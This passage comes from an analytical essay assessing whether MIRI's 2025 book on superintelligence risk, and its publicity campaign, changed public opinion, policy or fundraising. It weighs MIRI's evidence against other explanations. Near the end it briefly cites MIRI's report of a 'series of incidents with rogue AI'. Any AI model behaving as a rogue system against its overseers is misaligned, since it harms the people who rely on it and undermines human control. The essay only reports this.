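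| Millions of views of the authors' interviews | Presumably MIRI, from public view counts | Fewer views, though Yudkowsky already gave interviews | Partly |
| Mainstream coverage of the AI industry routinely mentions rogue superintelligence | MIRI's staff | Some increase, as AI improved and companies talked about superintelligence | Yes, by counting articles, but MIRI gave no count |
| Friends and strangers know more about the issue and take it more seriously | MIRI's staff, in conversation | Some increase, for the same reasons | No, though a survey could have tested it |
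| Talks with policymakers are "meaningfully more productive" than a year earlier | The MIRI staff who took part | Some improvement | No |
| Members of Congress say the book had a valuable impact on their thinking | The members, as reported by MIRI | They might have formed similar views from another source | No, because MIRI did not name them |

The easiest measures to check are mostly the furthest from MIRI's goal. A place on a bestseller list is a result of the book, but it shows only that people bought copies.

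Press coverage is a better measure of public discussion, but the book was one influence among many. Impressions also differ, since the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy thought the discussion had died down. MIRI's other claim about public discussion, that ideas like "grown, not crafted" were spreading, would be more useful to test. A journalist who uses that exact phrase quite possibly took it from the book or its authors, and anyone with access to a newspaper archive could count its uses before and after September 2025.

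The claim that talks with policymakers had become more productive has a different problem. It came from the MIRI staff who held the talks, and they made it in a request for $6 million. They may well have been right, but they were comparing late 2025 with late 2024. In that year AI models improved a great deal, the vice president read *AI 2027*, and MIRI's staff had another year of practice at explaining themselves to officials, any of which could also have made the talks more productive.

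The remarks by members of Congress are stronger evidence that the book itself made a difference, because the members credited it. But they were private compliments to the authors' employer, MIRI, which acknowledged that it "remains to be seen how much this translates into action".

Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026, according to MIRI. In late February he announced that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable, and his full announcement refers to the book. Members of Congress had been unwilling to give this sort of public support in June 2025. It does not show that the book changed Sherman's mind, since a politician who was already worried would also find the book useful to cite.

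Senator Bernie Sanders, whom the authors had helped to brief, gave a much less encouraging report. At a forum on AI that he hosted on 30 April, he said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quotes the remark, along with his hopeful comment that more and more people were becoming sensitive to the issue. Sanders was scolding Congress and may have exaggerated, but he was well placed to notice if the book had started a debate among his colleagues.

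### "The book feels like a slam dunk"

In its newsletter of 2 December 2025, MIRI (2025) called the launch "a success", citing the bestseller list, two lists of the year's best books and the range of people who had praised the book. In its fundraising appeal, from about the same time, MIRI said it was early to assess the book's impact confidently. These statements are compatible because the reasons in the newsletter concerned the book's reception rather than its impact.

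MIRI's wish to hire someone to measure its communications was sensible, but it came after the largest publicity campaign in its history. A public survey before the launch would have provided a baseline and would probably have cost little compared with MIRI's annual budget.

On the EA Forum, where MIRI also posted the appeal, one commenter asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the last several years. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI publishes some of this information in some years, but mainly looks for donors who will back unusual projects, many of which fail, in the hope of "the occasional home run". The employee added that people who want their money to buy a specific, known product should give less of it to MIRI.

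The commenter then asked which projects had been major successes, and how MIRI could tell that they had met their goals and that those goals were worthwhile. The employee, speaking personally, answered, "The book feels like a slam dunk". The employee also rated MIRI's earlier theoretical work on agents highly, and said that MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

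The admission of failure makes the employee's judgement a little more credible, but the employee did not answer the commenter's question about how anyone could tell. The commenter had also pointed out that other organisations change projects just as often and still answer such questions for their funders. One example was the Clean Air Task Force, whose political campaigns each differ from the last.

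The employee's defence works better for research than for publicity. Nobody can say in advance what a new theory of reasoning agents will be good for, and its value may take decades to appear. But a publicity campaign is meant to change what particular people believe and do, and pollsters routinely measure such changes. MIRI had set thresholds for preorders, but it does not seem to have published any for public opinion or for the actions it hoped officials would take.

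Another commenter thought a request this large needed much closer scrutiny, since the money could instead go to the world's poorest people, farm animals or other AI safety groups. The commenter also doubted that Yudkowsky understood modern AI well enough to influence policy on it. The employee replied that experts are divided about him, and that their disagreement about the danger should itself alarm people.

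### The fundraiser

The fundraiser was MIRI's first since 2019, and MIRI wanted to learn whether the people who had paid for its research would also pay for public warnings. Its target was $6 million, with $4.4 million to come from donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker that would match donations up to that amount. MIRI had enough money for about 15 months, and reaching the target would have extended this to two years.

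Donors gave $1,802,437, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That was about 41% of what MIRI had asked them for, but it secured all the matching funds and brought the total to $3.4 million, making the fundraiser the most successful in MIRI's history.

Most of the money came late. Donors had given $514,853 before Christmas Day, and they gave $582,427 on 31 December. According to the final accounts, about $380,000 of the match was still unclaimed at the start of that day. Someone who gives on the last day of the tax year to unlock matching funds may be responding to the deadline more than to anything that happened in September.

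New donors are the likeliest place to look for an effect of the book. MIRI counted about 350 donors, of whom 195 were new and gave 38% of the money, or roughly $685,000. Some of them may have discovered MIRI through the launch. But six years had passed since the last fundraiser, and anyone who had become worried about AI in that time, including everyone alarmed by ChatGPT, could be a first-time donor. MIRI did not say what had brought the new donors in. (It did mention that cryptocurrency prices had fallen that autumn, which may have kept some of its usual supporters from giving.)

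The larger gifts came after the deadline. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the original target. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI has not published the exact date of his gift. Together they gave about seven times as much as the 350 donors in December, and brought the total to $16.3 million, above MIRI's stretch target of $10 million. MIRI wrote that its reserves had roughly tripled.

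The fundraiser may have tested how donors felt about MIRI's new direction, but the result depends heavily on two people, and MIRI did not report why either of them gave. MIRI aimed the book at voters and officials, so a poor response from donors would not have shown that it had failed. The launch may have helped persuade Moskovitz to give, in which case it may have brought MIRI more money than it cost, even though the sales did not.

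### Changes of plan in 2026

Besides writing less and helping others more, MIRI planned to respond more to the news in 2026. It was unsure in December whether it could afford one or two new communications staff or many more. By March the team had grown from 5 people to 13, MIRI reported. (The five presumably leave out Yudkowsky and Soares.)

The larger team produced a lot of new content, including AI StopWatch, which MIRI announced in June. It publishes news and commentary seven days a week and has a podcast version. This fits the plan to respond to the news but is hard to reconcile with the plan to write less. It also marks a shift toward covering current events and away from the lasting material that MIRI's 2024 strategy had prioritized.

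StopWatch covers jobs, robots, privacy and other subjects besides extinction. MIRI hopes that people who come for those subjects will become more open to its view of the long-term danger. Roughly the same approach had disappointed the PauseAI volunteer in the copyright campaigns. StopWatch doesn't break Soares's rule about courage, since its writers are open about their larger worry, but it relies on the idea that smaller worries can lead people to the larger one.

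MIRI also carried out much of its plan to support other people's work. It promoted *The AI Doc*, a film made by others, wrote a set of answers for people who had just seen it, and told supporters it might help pay if they wanted to book a whole cinema. The film's team told MIRI that it sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. That is more than six times the number of American hardcovers the book sold in its first two weeks. MIRI still thought the film had not reached "a critical mass". The animation channel Rational Animations released a video inspired by chapter 10 of the book, on why alignment is so difficult.

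Translations came out more slowly. The book was available in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian by March 2026, and in Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese by June. MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later that year. The Mandarin edition may matter most, because the halt MIRI wants would need China's agreement.

The plan to measure results has produced the least visible progress. MIRI has not said whether any of its new employees has that job. In June it reported that a talk Soares gave at Harvard had "made waves", citing a survey of views on AI risk before and after the event. This was a better kind of evidence than MIRI had offered for the book, but MIRI gave no numbers, and a survey taken at the end of a talk cannot show whether the audience still agreed a month later.

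MIRI does not seem to have published a review of the launch by early December 2026. On the book's first anniversary, 16 September, MIRI gave away 1,000 e-books and posted an essay about how AI had changed since publication and how well the book had aged. The book's claims could be right even if the campaign failed to persuade people, so how well the book aged does not show whether the launch succeeded.

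By then it had also become much harder to isolate the book's effect. That month, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported alarm in Congress after insiders at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. MIRI later wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun, and pointed to a resignation from Anthropic, calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. Some members of Congress may have taken those warnings more seriously because they had read the book. MIRI could still ask the members who praised it in 2025 whether they did anything differently before September 2026.
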